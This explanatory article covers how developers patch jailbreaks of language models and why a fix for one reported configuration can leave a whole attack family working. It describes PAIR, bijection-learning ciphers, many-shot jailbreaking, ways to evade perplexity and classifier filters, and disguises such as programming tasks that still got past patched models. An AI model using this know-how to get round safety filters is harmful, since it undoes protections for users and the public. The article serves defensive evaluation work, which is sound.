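# Patching a Jailbreak: Fixing the Reported Attack and Fixing the Whole Attack Family

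## Jailbreaks, attack families and patches

Large language models respond to written requests by producing text and, increasingly, by taking actions on a computer. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google try to stop their models from helping with tasks such as building weapons or breaking into computer systems. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help anyway. *SoK* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, says that jailbreaks get past "guardrails", meaning the policies, system messages and automatic classifiers that constrain a model while it runs. Most developers also train the model itself to refuse, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to get round that training and draw out harmful assistance.

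Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, although of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. Because even the more resistant models can still be jailbroken, repair is a routine part of running a model.

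### One method, many attacks

Some jailbreaks are single texts that people copy from one another. Many of the jailbreaks that researchers study are methods with adjustable settings, and changing the settings produces a different prompt. An attack family is the set of all attacks that one method can produce, and it can be large.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which uses one model to jailbreak another. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge, usually another model, marks the answer as a jailbreak or not. If it is not, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the mark, and writes a new version. The target receives each version without the earlier ones, so it has no record of the failed attempts. The loop ends at the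 first success or after a fixed number of rounds.

Users of PAIR can vary the attacker model, its instructions, the number of rounds, and the number of separate parallel conversations (streams). The instructions come in three templates, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Chao and colleagues mostly used thirty streams of up to three rounds each, which gives at most 90 prompts per request. The resulting prompts are readable prose.

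Bijection learning teaches the target model a code through an explanation and worked examples, then poses the harmful request in that code. The model answers in code, and the attacker decodes the answer. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, and *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) used mappings from letters to other letters, numbers or symbols. The attacker can vary the kind of symbol, how many letters of the alphabet change, and how many examples the target gets. The target produces gibberish if the code is too hard for it, and the attack also weakens if the code is too easy. The attacker draws the code at random, so every attempt can use a new one. The 26 letters of the alphabet can be arranged in about 4 × 10^26 different orders, so blocking one code would leave almost all the others available.

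A configuration is a specific choice for every setting of an attack. In PAIR, for instance, one configuration is the role-play template with two rounds, one stream and a given attacker model. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested nine configurations of PAIR (three templates at three depths) and 36 of bijection learning. It describes the PAIR set as a reduced version of what the method allows. Success varied widely between configurations, and different configurations succeeded on different requests.

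A variant is any member of the family other than the reported one, so which attacks count as variants depends on the report. If two researchers send two developers different settings of PAIR, the case reported to each developer is a variant for the other.

The breadth of a family, meaning how many forms a technique can take, is also separate from the breadth of a jailbreak in Anthropic's sense. "Universal" refers to how many kinds of forbidden help one technique unlocks, and a technique that unlocks only a few kinds can still have many variants.

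### How testers count successes

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which it gets a harmful answer. If a tester tries an attack on 50 requests and gets harmful answers to 20 of them, the ASR is 40%.

That definition doesn't specify how many tries each request gets. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request is commonly counted as a success if any try succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, the same attack succeeds 1% of the time with one try and about 60% of the time with 90. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, 100 times each without a jailbreak. For half of the requests, at least one of the 100 answers counted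 as harmful under the stricter of the two scoring methods they compared. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model, patched or not, will keep refusing.

The other open question is who decides whether an answer is harmful. Testers produce too many answers for people to read, so they use an automatic judge, a program that takes the request and the answer and returns a verdict. The crudest judges search for stock refusal phrases and count an answer as a success if they find none. Better judges are language models, some trained for the task and others only prompted to grade. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used set of harmful requests with its own trained judge, requires the answer to be an unambiguous and substantial instance of what the request asked for. Answers with warnings attached and code with errors still count, but discussing the behaviour without carrying it out does not.

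The trained HarmBench judge answers "Yes" or "No". Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, turns the probabilities of those two words into a score, p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)). Other judges grade the quality of the answer. Under the instructions of StrongREJECT, another benchmark, a refusal scores zero, and any other answer gets marks from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The tester averages these marks and rescales the result to a 0 to 1 scale. Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

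An attack's measured success rate can depend largely on the choice of judge. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, the attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases by the stock-phrase method and in 2.7% by the StrongREJECT instructions. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

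For someone testing a patch, a harmful answer that the judge passes as safe is a more dangerous error than a false alarm. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three human experts on 100 prompts and answers. They chose Llama Guard because it raised few false alarms (7%), though it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. That choice is defensible for researchers who do not want to overstate their own attack, but it would be a bad one for retesting a patch, because every harmful answer the judge misses looks like a success for the patch.

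Gao's comparison of judges with human labels on 596 answers is a better guide to which judge to use. The HarmBench judge caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three small chat models prompted to grade caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Adding a sentence of refusal before unchanged harmful text reversed 39% to 88% of their correct "harmful" verdicts. A patch that taught a model to apologise and then answer anyway could therefore score well with judges like these.

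Some researchers combine judges. *Training with Honeypots* (2026), for example, averages the scores of four. Huang and colleagues had people check every answer their automatic judge flagged and discard the false alarms. This suits a paper about an attack, but it leaves the answers marked safe unchecked, and after a patch those answers need human review most.

### Where a patch can act

A patch is any change meant to stop a reported attack. The developer can make it in several places:

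- An input filter runs on the request before the model answers. It may be a simple rule or a classifier, a smaller AI system trained to recognise harmful requests.
- An output filter runs on the answer, either when it is complete or while the model is still writing. OpenAI scans certain GPT-5.6 conversations this way. It also runs classifiers on the activations of the larger GPT-5.6 models, meaning their internal numerical states, and these can interrupt an answer partway through.
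- Further training changes the model itself, typically by adding examples of the attack together with the refusal that the developer wants.
- The system prompt is the standing instruction that the developer places ahead of each conversation. Changing it needs no training. OpenAI keeps its policy on when GPT-5.6 must ask a user for confirmation there, partly so that it can update the policy quickly.
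- The product around the model covers who may use it and what happens after a filter triggers. Anthropic passes blocked Fable 5 requests to a less capable model, and OpenAI reserves the most sensitive capabilities for trusted users.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* groups safeguards by purpose. System safeguards stop people who have access to the system from eliciting harmful behaviour, and access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the system at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time, and a developer's process for repairing jailbreaks is one of them.

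Developers stack these layers because each one sometimes fails. Anthropic runs its classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. When developers test a repair, the result holds only for the layers that were switched on. OpenAI runs its published jailbreak evaluation on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in production. This is a good way to measure the model, but it gives little evidence about whether a patched filter works. The layers also differ in the information they can use. A PAIR prompt gives an input filter ordinary sentences to classify. In bijection learning, both the request and the answer are encoded, so an input or output filter trained on plain English has little usable information.

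### From report to release

OpenAI describes its handling of jailbreak reports as "reproduce, mitigate and retest". Counting the initial report and the final release, the cycle has five steps.

The cycle of reporting and patching often fails to start because many companies have no good way to receive reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any sort. AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI screenshots of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and got an automated reply. Google relies on feedback tools inside its products, where a user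 can flag a bad response but has nowhere to describe the method that produced it. A developer that receives only the response has to work out for itself which attack family to patch.

Next the developer reproduces the attack by running the reported prompt against the current system. This can take many runs because answers vary. The result is usually a small collection of prompts and answers, all from one configuration or close to it.

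The developer then makes the patch, which is the first step where the scope can shrink. The obvious material to use is the collection of examples from the previous step, but these all share the template, code or number of rounds that the reporter happened to choose. A filter trained only on them may learn to recognise those features instead of the method.

The second point comes at the retest. The reported prompt is the obvious one to test because it is already at hand, everyone agrees that it used to work, and the reporter will try it again. But if the developer tests only on that prompt, or on fresh prompts from the same configuration, a patch that blocks only that configuration gets the same score as one that blocks the whole family.

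A patch can be too narrow, and so can the test of it. A developer who builds a patch from one configuration but tests it on many will find the gap before release. If the developer builds it from many configurations but tests it on only one, the patch may be excellent, but the test can't show that. It is worse when both are narrow, because the test then misses the same attacks as the patch. Testers can also search for new attacks instead of replaying old ones. When the UK institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and switched off selected protections so that they could probe individual parts.

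In the last step, the developer releases the patch and states what it has fixed. The claim "This attack no longer works" covers one configuration, as does Anthropic's report that a new classifier blocks a specific technique against Fable 5 in over 99% of cases. Replaying the attack can support such a claim if the test uses enough requests, tries each one enough times, and has a judge that catches most harmful answers. The claim "Attacks of this kind no longer work" covers a family. To support it, the developer has to define which attacks belong to the family, then test members that were not used to make the patch. A single working variant would disprove this broader claim without disproving the narrower one.

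## Measuring how much of a family one reported configuration covers

A developer who receives one working prompt needs to know what the other prompts in its family can do. Maple and colleagues published the most direct evidence on this in May 2026. They ran every combination of a few attack settings on the same requests and compared which requests each combination unlocked.

They took 100 requests from HarmBench, in proportion to the size of its seven harm categories, and used the HarmBench judge to mark the answers. They ran PAIR against Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the attacker model, a single stream, and three templates at one, two and three rounds. They ran bijection learning against the same two targets and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For this attack, they varied how many letters of the alphabet the code left unchanged (0, 5, 10, 13, 18 or 26) and how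 many worked examples the target received (1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10), which gave 36 configurations and 3,600 answers per model.

### Best, mean and union

Attack papers usually report the ASR of their best configuration. Maple and colleagues propose two more figures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the gap between the best and the mean ASR, as a fraction of the best:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

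It is 0 if all configurations do equally well, and it approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one tested configuration unlocks:

UC = requests unlocked by at least one configuration / all requests tested

The best configuration for PAIR on Mistral, the authority template with three rounds, had an ASR of 69%. The nine configurations' ASRs average 39.7%, so VSM is (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.425. For 88 of the 100 requests, at least one configuration succeeded, so UC is 88%. For bijection learning on the same model, the best ASR was 81% and the mean was 15.94%, so VSM is (81 − 15.94) / 81 = 0.803. For each of the 100 requests, at least one of the 36 configurations succeeded, so UC is 100%.

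| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC | UC minus best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% | 19 points |
| PAIR, Qwen | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% | 18 points |
| Bijection, Mistral | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% | 19 points |
| Bijection, Qwen | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% | 33 points |
| Bijection, Llama | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% | 26 points |

VSM helps check whether a headline ASR is typical. In an example from Maple and colleagues, one attack has a headline ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8, and another has 50% and 0.2. Their mean ASRs are 16% and 40%, so the attack with the lower headline ASR succeeds more often on average.

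VSM is less useful for planning a repair because it depends heavily on which configurations the tester includes. Six of the nine PAIR configurations stop after one or two rounds, which pulls the mean down. If we count only the three-round configurations on Mistral, the mean is 59% and VSM falls from 0.425 to 0.14. The mean also treats all configurations as equally likely, but an attacker who has read the paper will start with the best one.

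UC also depends on the tester's choices, but adding a configuration can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Bijection learning had 36 chances at each request, so its 100% and PAIR's 88% are not a fair comparison of the two methods. UC is also a minimum for the whole family, since other attacker models or more streams might have succeeded on some of the 12 requests that PAIR missed.

### What a narrow patch leaves open

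UC describes a family before any repair. Afterwards the developer needs the residual coverage, which is the share of requests that some member of the family can still unlock. If a patch closes some configurations and doesn't affect the others, then:

residual coverage = UC − share of requests that only the closed configurations unlock

The full results for bijection learning on Mistral show how much of the family one configuration can leave uncovered. The last column gives the union of each row, and the last row gives the union of each column.

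| Letters unchanged | 1 example | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 5 | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| 10 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 13 | 15% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 18% |
| 18 | 23% | 12% | 12% | 15% | 13% | 12% | 42% |
| 26 | 81% | 80% | 51% | 70% | 63% | 49% | 95% |
| Union | 96% | 84% | 57% | 76% | 67% | 55% | 100% |

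Suppose a researcher reports the best cell (26 letters unchanged, one example) and the developer's patch blocks that cell completely and nothing else. A retest of that configuration would show its ASR falling from 81% to zero, but an attacker who supplied two examples instead of one would still succeed on 80% of requests. The two-example column as a whole covers 84%, so residual coverage is between 84% and 100%. The published grid can't narrow this range because it gives totals and doesn't list which requests each cell unlocked.

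Other configurations can still unlock most of the 81 requests that the blocked configuration could unlock. Subtracting the best ASR from UC, which gives 19%, therefore badly understates what remains after the patch, because it counts only the requests that the best configuration missed.

The shortcut fails completely when configurations overlap. If two templates unlock the same 80 requests out of 100, the best ASR, the mean and UC are all 80%, so VSM and the gap between UC and the best ASR are both zero. If the developer then blocks one template, the attacker switches to the other and loses nothing. A small gap is therefore no evidence that a narrow patch will work.

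The same holds for PAIR. Blocking only the three-round authority configuration on Mistral leaves at least 75% of requests open to attack, because the three templates together succeed on that share with two rounds. Blocking the authority template at any number of rounds would still leave the logical template, which alone succeeds on 55% of requests on Mistral and 64% on Qwen.

A developer could instead repair the whole bottom row of the bijection grid, so that the attack fails whenever all 26 letters stay the same, however many examples it uses. On Mistral, the row above covers 42% of requests, so at least that much coverage would remain. The remaining coverage can be calculated exactly for Qwen and Llama, because every row except the bottom two is zero. Repairing the bottom row would cut coverage from 85% to 12% on Qwen and from 43% to 16% on Llama, whereas blocking only the best cell would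 leave at least 40% and 26%. The wider repair is much better on all the available figures, but the coverage it leaves varies a lot between models.

These figures are calculated from Maple and colleagues' results on unpatched models, so they can't show whether blocking one configuration would weaken its neighbours. Real patches sometimes do weaken other variants, and residual coverage would then be lower than calculated here.

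### A cipher that changes nothing

In the bottom row of the grid, all 26 letters stay unchanged, which Huang and colleagues, who devised the attack, note "equals writing in plaintext". The most successful attack on Mistral was in this row, so it made the request in ordinary English, after explaining a code that changes nothing and giving one worked example. The best cells on Qwen and Llama are also in this row.

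This row covers 95 of the 100 requests that succeeded on Mistral, 83 of 85 on Qwen and 31 of 43 on Llama. The remaining 5, 2 and 12 requests needed a code that changed letters.

It's unclear how much of this row's success is due to the attack. Measuring that requires sending the bare requests to the same models, and Maple and colleagues give no such baseline. *HarmBench* reports one for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which was trained with no specific safety measures and complied with about 46% of direct requests. If each of six tries had an independent 46% chance, together they would unlock 98% of requests, compared with the 95% unlocked by the six cells of the bottom row. Real tries are less independent because some requests are harder than others, so six direct tries per request would probably unlock less than 98%. Still, a large part of the 95% may be requests that a permissive model would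 have answered without the attack.

Llama is the exception. When the code left all letters unchanged, the model gave harmful answers to 1% of requests after one example and 17% after two. An increase this large suggests that the examples themselves weakened its refusals. Llama also had the most requests that got harmful answers only when the code changed letters, so it provides the best evidence of the three models that variants of this attack work on additional requests.

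The grid would probably look different on a large commercial model. When Huang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the code on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, changing a moderate number of letters worked best, and easier codes brought more refusals. The small models in the later study refused weakly when the code was easy and could not learn the hard codes, so attacks on them succeeded mostly when there was no code to learn. The many cells at or near zero, which produce VSM values above 0.8, may largely reflect these models' limited abilities. Maple and colleagues left out closed frontier models because testing so many configurations through a paid service would have cost too much. Their percentages are therefore a poor forecast for such models, though the method of calculating residual coverage still applies.

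In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 requests to eight open models, first unmodified as a baseline and then inside jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the baseline rate was already more than half the rate under attack. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreak's form and refused for that reason, or they may have failed to understand the transformed request.

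### Different templates or more tries

Maple and colleagues describe the PAIR templates as complementary, because each succeeds on requests where the others fail. Some of that difference would occur by chance, because PAIR's attacker model writes new prompts on every run, so even two runs of the same template would succeed on somewhat different requests.

With one round on Mistral, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. If these successes were independent, the chance that all three would fail on a request would be 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 = 0.51, so at least one would succeed on 49% of requests. The same calculation gives 79% for two rounds and 93% for three. The observed figures for one, two and three rounds were 48%, 75% and 88%. On Qwen, the predicted figures are 68%, 92% and 96%, and the study found 66%, 88% and 93%.

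The unions are slightly smaller than these predictions in all six cases, which suggests that the same requests tend to be easy for every template. If each template specialised in requests on which the others fail, the unions would be larger than predicted. The differences are too small to establish firmly with 100 requests, but the results show no sign of specialisation.

Running the best template three times would show how much of the gain from using three templates comes from their variety and how much from extra tries. The authority template succeeds on 69% of requests with three rounds. If it always succeeded on the same requests, three runs would still cover 69%. If every request instead had an independent 69% chance of success on each run, three runs would cover 1 − 0.31³, or 97%. The actual figure must lie between these two, as does the 88% that the three different templates achieved.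 If it were about 88%, the variety of templates would have added nothing beyond extra tries. If it were about 70%, variety would explain nearly all of the gain. Maple and colleagues ran each template once at each depth, so their data fit both explanations.

Three separate one-round runs of the authority template could cover at most 1 − 0.76³ = 56% of requests on Mistral, but one run with three rounds reached 69%. The other two templates also exceeded their equivalent limits, with 53% against 47% and 55% against 43%. Using earlier failures to rewrite the prompt therefore seems to help more than extra tries alone. This pattern is absent on Qwen, where the three-round results are close to the limit.

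Repeated tries alone can produce gains as large as these. Nguyen and colleagues tested DeepInception, which wraps a request in a fixed science-fiction scenario, on Vicuna, a small open model. It succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, and on 66% when they asked for five answers to the same prompts. This 34-point gain, with no change of configuration, is larger than any gap between best ASR and UC in the table above.

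*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack that depends even more directly on configurations. Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Its inventors generated eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request, and reported an ASR of 89%. They compared this with 31% for another attack that got only one answer per request. With 392 tries, even a small chance of success per try usually produces at least one success.

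Chouldechova and colleagues separated the two effects by collecting 49 answers at each of the 49 settings, for 100 requests and two Llama 2 models. The success rate of single answers stayed near 20% at almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. They attribute the gain to taking many samples of more random output rather than to a weakness at particular settings. In another test, they sent each bare request 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a very random setting, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, with about 50 tries. The comparison is rough because the judges differed and some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

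There is also evidence against repeating prompts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that randomly changes the prompt before each try. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a later analysis of this attack, its inventors found in experiments that drawing several answers to each altered prompt did not make the attack more efficient. For this attack, new prompts were a better use of tries than repeats. Attacks differ in this respect, so nobody can assume the answer for PAIR.

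A tester can separate these effects by collecting the same number of answers from the target under three conditions: bare requests, the best configuration run repeatedly, and a mixture of configurations. The difference between the first two measures the effect of the attack, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of variety. Nguyen and colleagues recommend matching the number of answers in this way. Three PAIR templates with three rounds each can draw up to nine answers, so the fair baseline is nine bare requests rather than one.

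If repetition explains most of UC, the reported configuration is more dangerous than its single-run ASR suggests, and a retest needs more tries per request. If variety explains most of it, the retest needs more configurations. In both cases, a patch that blocks only the authority template leaves the other two working, so the residual coverage calculated above still holds.

More tries also make a false success more likely, because UC counts a request as unlocked if the judge flags even one answer. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly mark about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 independent tries. After 36 tries, the number of bijection configurations, it would wrongly mark 30%. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), the HarmBench judge had a false alarm rate of 26.8% on a mixed set of 300 prompts and answers, mostly because of harmless examples.

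In the bijection results, 24 of the 36 cells are zero for both Qwen and Llama. The judge flagged none of the 2,400 answers from each model in those cells, so it evidently doesn't classify gibberish as harmful help. It could still err on readable answers, and its error rate may change once the developer has patched the model. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the HarmBench judge's false positive rate was 1% for GPT-4o and 43% for a model with a defence called circuit breaking.

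### Is the best case enough?

Maple and colleagues would report the best-case ASR alongside the other figures, because readers cannot tell from a maximum whether other configurations succeed on different requests. They consider the strongest counterargument to be that best-case ASR is the right figure to report, since it represents what an attacker can actually do. They keep it because it correctly describes the strongest single configuration.

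Their reply could go further, because an attacker who can pick the best configuration can usually try a second one when the first fails. That attacker's actual success rate is closer to UC than to the best ASR. The objection holds for attackers who get very few tries, for example because the developer closes accounts after a few blocked requests. On Mistral, though, the six configurations with one worked example were enough to unlock 96% of requests.

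The MLCommons benchmark still uses ASR as a measure despite this argument. Maple, Yucel and colleagues kept it because it is familiar and allows comparison with earlier work, although their paper cites the May paper and shares a lead author with it. For each attack, they tried a range of configurations on about 15 requests and selected those with the highest ASR. This is reasonable for comparing models under strong attacks, but a developer can't use the results to work out how much of a family a patch has to stop.

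The other objection is that researchers can already infer the spread from published ablations, which are experiments that vary one setting at a time. Maple and colleagues reply that ablations give an ASR for each setting but rarely show which requests succeed under more than one. In their example, CodeAttack, which hides requests in computer code, succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude 2 when written in Python and on 74% when written in Go. From those numbers alone, the share of requests that succeeded in at least one language could be anywhere from 74%, if every Python success was also a Go success, to 98%, if none was.

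They add that this takes little extra work, since anyone who reports a best configuration has already run the others. A useful record for a developer is a table with a row for each request and a column for each configuration, marked wherever the attack succeeded. Before building a patch, the developer can delete the columns it should close and see the residual coverage to expect if the patch doesn't affect the other configurations. Repeating the tests on the patched system gives the actual residual coverage for the configurations in the table.

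## Why a patch can stop the reported attack and leave the weakness

The residual coverage calculations assumed that a patch blocks some configurations and has no effect on the rest. How many configurations a real patch affects depends on which features of the attack it responds to and on why the model has the weakness.

### Filters learn what their examples have in common

A classifier learns to tell two sets of text apart, and it can use any difference that separates them. If every jailbreak in the training set describes a persona and no harmless prompt does, the classifier can score perfectly by detecting personas. Training doesn't require it to detect the harmful purpose as well.

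Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained several detectors on public collections of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. One detector ignored word order and used only word frequencies, weighted by how rare each word is, yet it caught 95.7% of the jailbreaks in the test set. The best detector, a small language model called BERT that reads words in context, caught 98.3%. Common keywords in the jailbreaks included "OpenAI", "guidelines", "ethical" and "DAN", the name of a well-known jailbreak persona. These prompts were recognizable by their vocabulary because the people who wrote them were arguing with a chatbot about its rules, but a request in a secret code contains none of these words.

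Hawkins and colleagues then tested how well BERT performs on jailbreak strategies that were not in its training data. They sorted the jailbreaks by type, removed all prompts of one type from the training data, trained BERT on the rest and tested it on the removed type.

| Type left out of training | Jailbreaks caught | Change from 98.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Role play as a character | 96% | −2.3 points |
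| Acting as a superior model | 100% | +1.7 points |
| "Sudo" (administrator) mode | 100% | +1.7 points |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 96% | −2.3 points |
| Ethical appeal | 92% | −6.3 points |

These drops are small, which suggests that a filter can recognise some attacks it has not seen before. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the superior-model, sudo and simulated-jailbreaking prompts are closely related, so training on two of these types helps the detector catch the third. Ethical appeals, which give the model a moral reason to break its rules, resemble the other types least and got past the detector most often. The detector still ranked them above almost all ordinary prompts, so a lower threshold would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms.

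The test was also fairly easy. An automatic classifier with an accuracy of just over 80% assigned most of the type labels, so some prompts of the "left-out" type probably stayed in the training data. The collection also excluded prompts in languages other than English and prompts made of seemingly random characters. The results are therefore good evidence that a detector can generalise between strategies expressed in similar English, but not that it can generalise to attacks that change the form of the text.

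Even an 8% miss rate helps an attacker who can keep trying. If each of ten differently worded ethical appeals has an independent 8% chance of getting past the detector, there is a 57% chance that at least one will, though the model behind the detector might still refuse it.

Filters do much worse when attacks have less in common. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested several input filters against five attacks, using 100 harmful requests and the HarmBench judge. They gave each attack a fixed number of tries per request, between 5 and 80, and counted a request as unlocked if any try succeeded. The table gives their results on Vicuna.

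| Input filter | DSN | Adaptive | Refusal suppression | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 91% |
| Perplexity filter | 1% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 57% | 94% |
| WildGuard | 3% | 0% | 2% | 23% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-safeguard | 18% | 18% | 17% | 26% | 62% |
| All four together | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 10% |

The perplexity filter shows most clearly how this happens. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

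perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. Gibberish has higher perplexity than ordinary prose. DSN adds a string computed by an optimisation program, and such strings usually look like gibberish, so the filter cut DSN's success rate from 93% to 1%. The filter had no effect on attacks written in readable sentences.

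The Adaptive attack also contains a computed string, but it succeeded on every request despite the filter, probably because it combines the string with a readable template, which lowers the average score over the whole prompt. A version of the filter that scores ten tokens at a time would be harder to evade this way. Luo and Han dropped that version earlier, when they kept only the filters that did the least damage to ordinary answers.

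Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that Meta trained to detect attack prompts, had almost the opposite results. It completely blocked Adaptive and refusal suppression but did nothing against ReNeLLM, in which another model rewrites the request and hides it inside a different task. A developer who had received only a report of the Adaptive attack could install Prompt Guard 2, see the attack's success rate fall from 100% to zero, and reasonably believe the problem was solved.

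The table shows which features each filter depends on. It doesn't measure how well a filter handles variants of one attack, because it covers five different families. But a filter will also miss variants within a family if changing a setting removes the features it depends on, as switching to a new code does in bijection learning.

Each of the four filters blocks many of the attacks that the others miss, but with all four on, ReNeLLM still succeeded on 10% of requests to Vicuna and 21% to GPT-3.5. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success on unprotected models and did not adapt them to the filters, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

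### Safety training covers less than the model understands

Patches that retrain the model have a related problem. In general training, a model learns to read many kinds of text, including different languages, programming languages, puzzles, ciphers and file formats. Safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary forms. The model can therefore understand a request written in a form in which it never learned to refuse.

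Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt called this mismatched generalisation in their 2023 paper *Jailbroken*. They also described a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse. Mismatched generalisation matters more for patching because it predicts where the next variant will come from. It also predicts that the problem can grow as models improve, since a more capable model understands more forms of text and its safety training has to cover them too.

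Luo and Han tested GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) without filters, sending the same 100 requests in plain English and disguised in several ways. The results show the pattern in both models.

| Form of the request | Tries | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 5 | 7% | 5% |
| Best of three well-known personas | 5 | 0% | 1% |
| Plain English | 36 | 8% | 6% |
| Translated into nine languages | 36 | 0% | 0% |
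| Scrambled or reversed text | 36 | 80% | 0% |
| Programming task | 36 | 97% | 24% |
| Hidden among other questions or in a game | 36 | 98% | 60% |

The persona attacks were once among the best-known jailbreaks, and they still get Vicuna to comply with at least 95% of requests. On the two newer models, they work less often than asking directly. Luo and Han think the likely cause is safety training against fixed personas. Yet GPT-4o, which never complied with a persona attack, complied with 97% of the same requests when they were written as programming tasks. Its training had thoroughly covered persona attacks but barely affected how it handled the same requests as programming tasks.

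The persona results also show how a retest can mislead. A developer who retested GPT-4o with only the old personas would measure an ASR of zero, although the model still answers 7% of the requests when they are undisguised. The model may have learned to treat this kind of persona as a warning sign, and the persona is a surface feature like those the filters rely on.

Training a model on the reported attack teaches it to refuse that form of the attack, but it may not learn to refuse other forms. Developers can broaden what it learns by adding generated variants to the training data, but they still have to choose which variants to generate.

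### Making an attack more expensive

A patch can also affect every variant in a family of attacks and still leave the weakness in place. Many-shot jailbreaking is the clearest example. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request at the end. The model picks up the pattern from these examples, or "shots", and continues it. The main thing the attacker can vary is the number of examples.

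Researchers found in 2024 that the effect follows a power law over a wide range of lengths. In its simplest form, with n examples:

L(n) = C × n^(−α)

L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, so a lower L means a harmful answer is more likely. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship is a falling straight line, with C setting its height and α its steepness.

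Rylan Schaeffer, who worked on the 2024 research, writes that fine-tuning "merely increased the necessary number of shots". In the formula, the training raised C but did not change α. An attacker needs n = (C/T)^(1/α) examples to bring L down to a target T. Suppose α is 0.5 and C/T is 8, so the attacker needs 64 examples. If a patch doubles C, the attacker needs 256.

A developer who received the 64-example version and retested with 64 examples would find the attack much less effective, but the 256-example version would work as well as the original did before the patch. The only firm limit on the number of examples is the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. If the patch pushes the required number beyond that limit, it stops the attack, but the developer may make the attack possible again later by giving the model a longer window. Attackers can also combine many-shot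 jailbreaking with other attacks, which reduces the number of examples they need.

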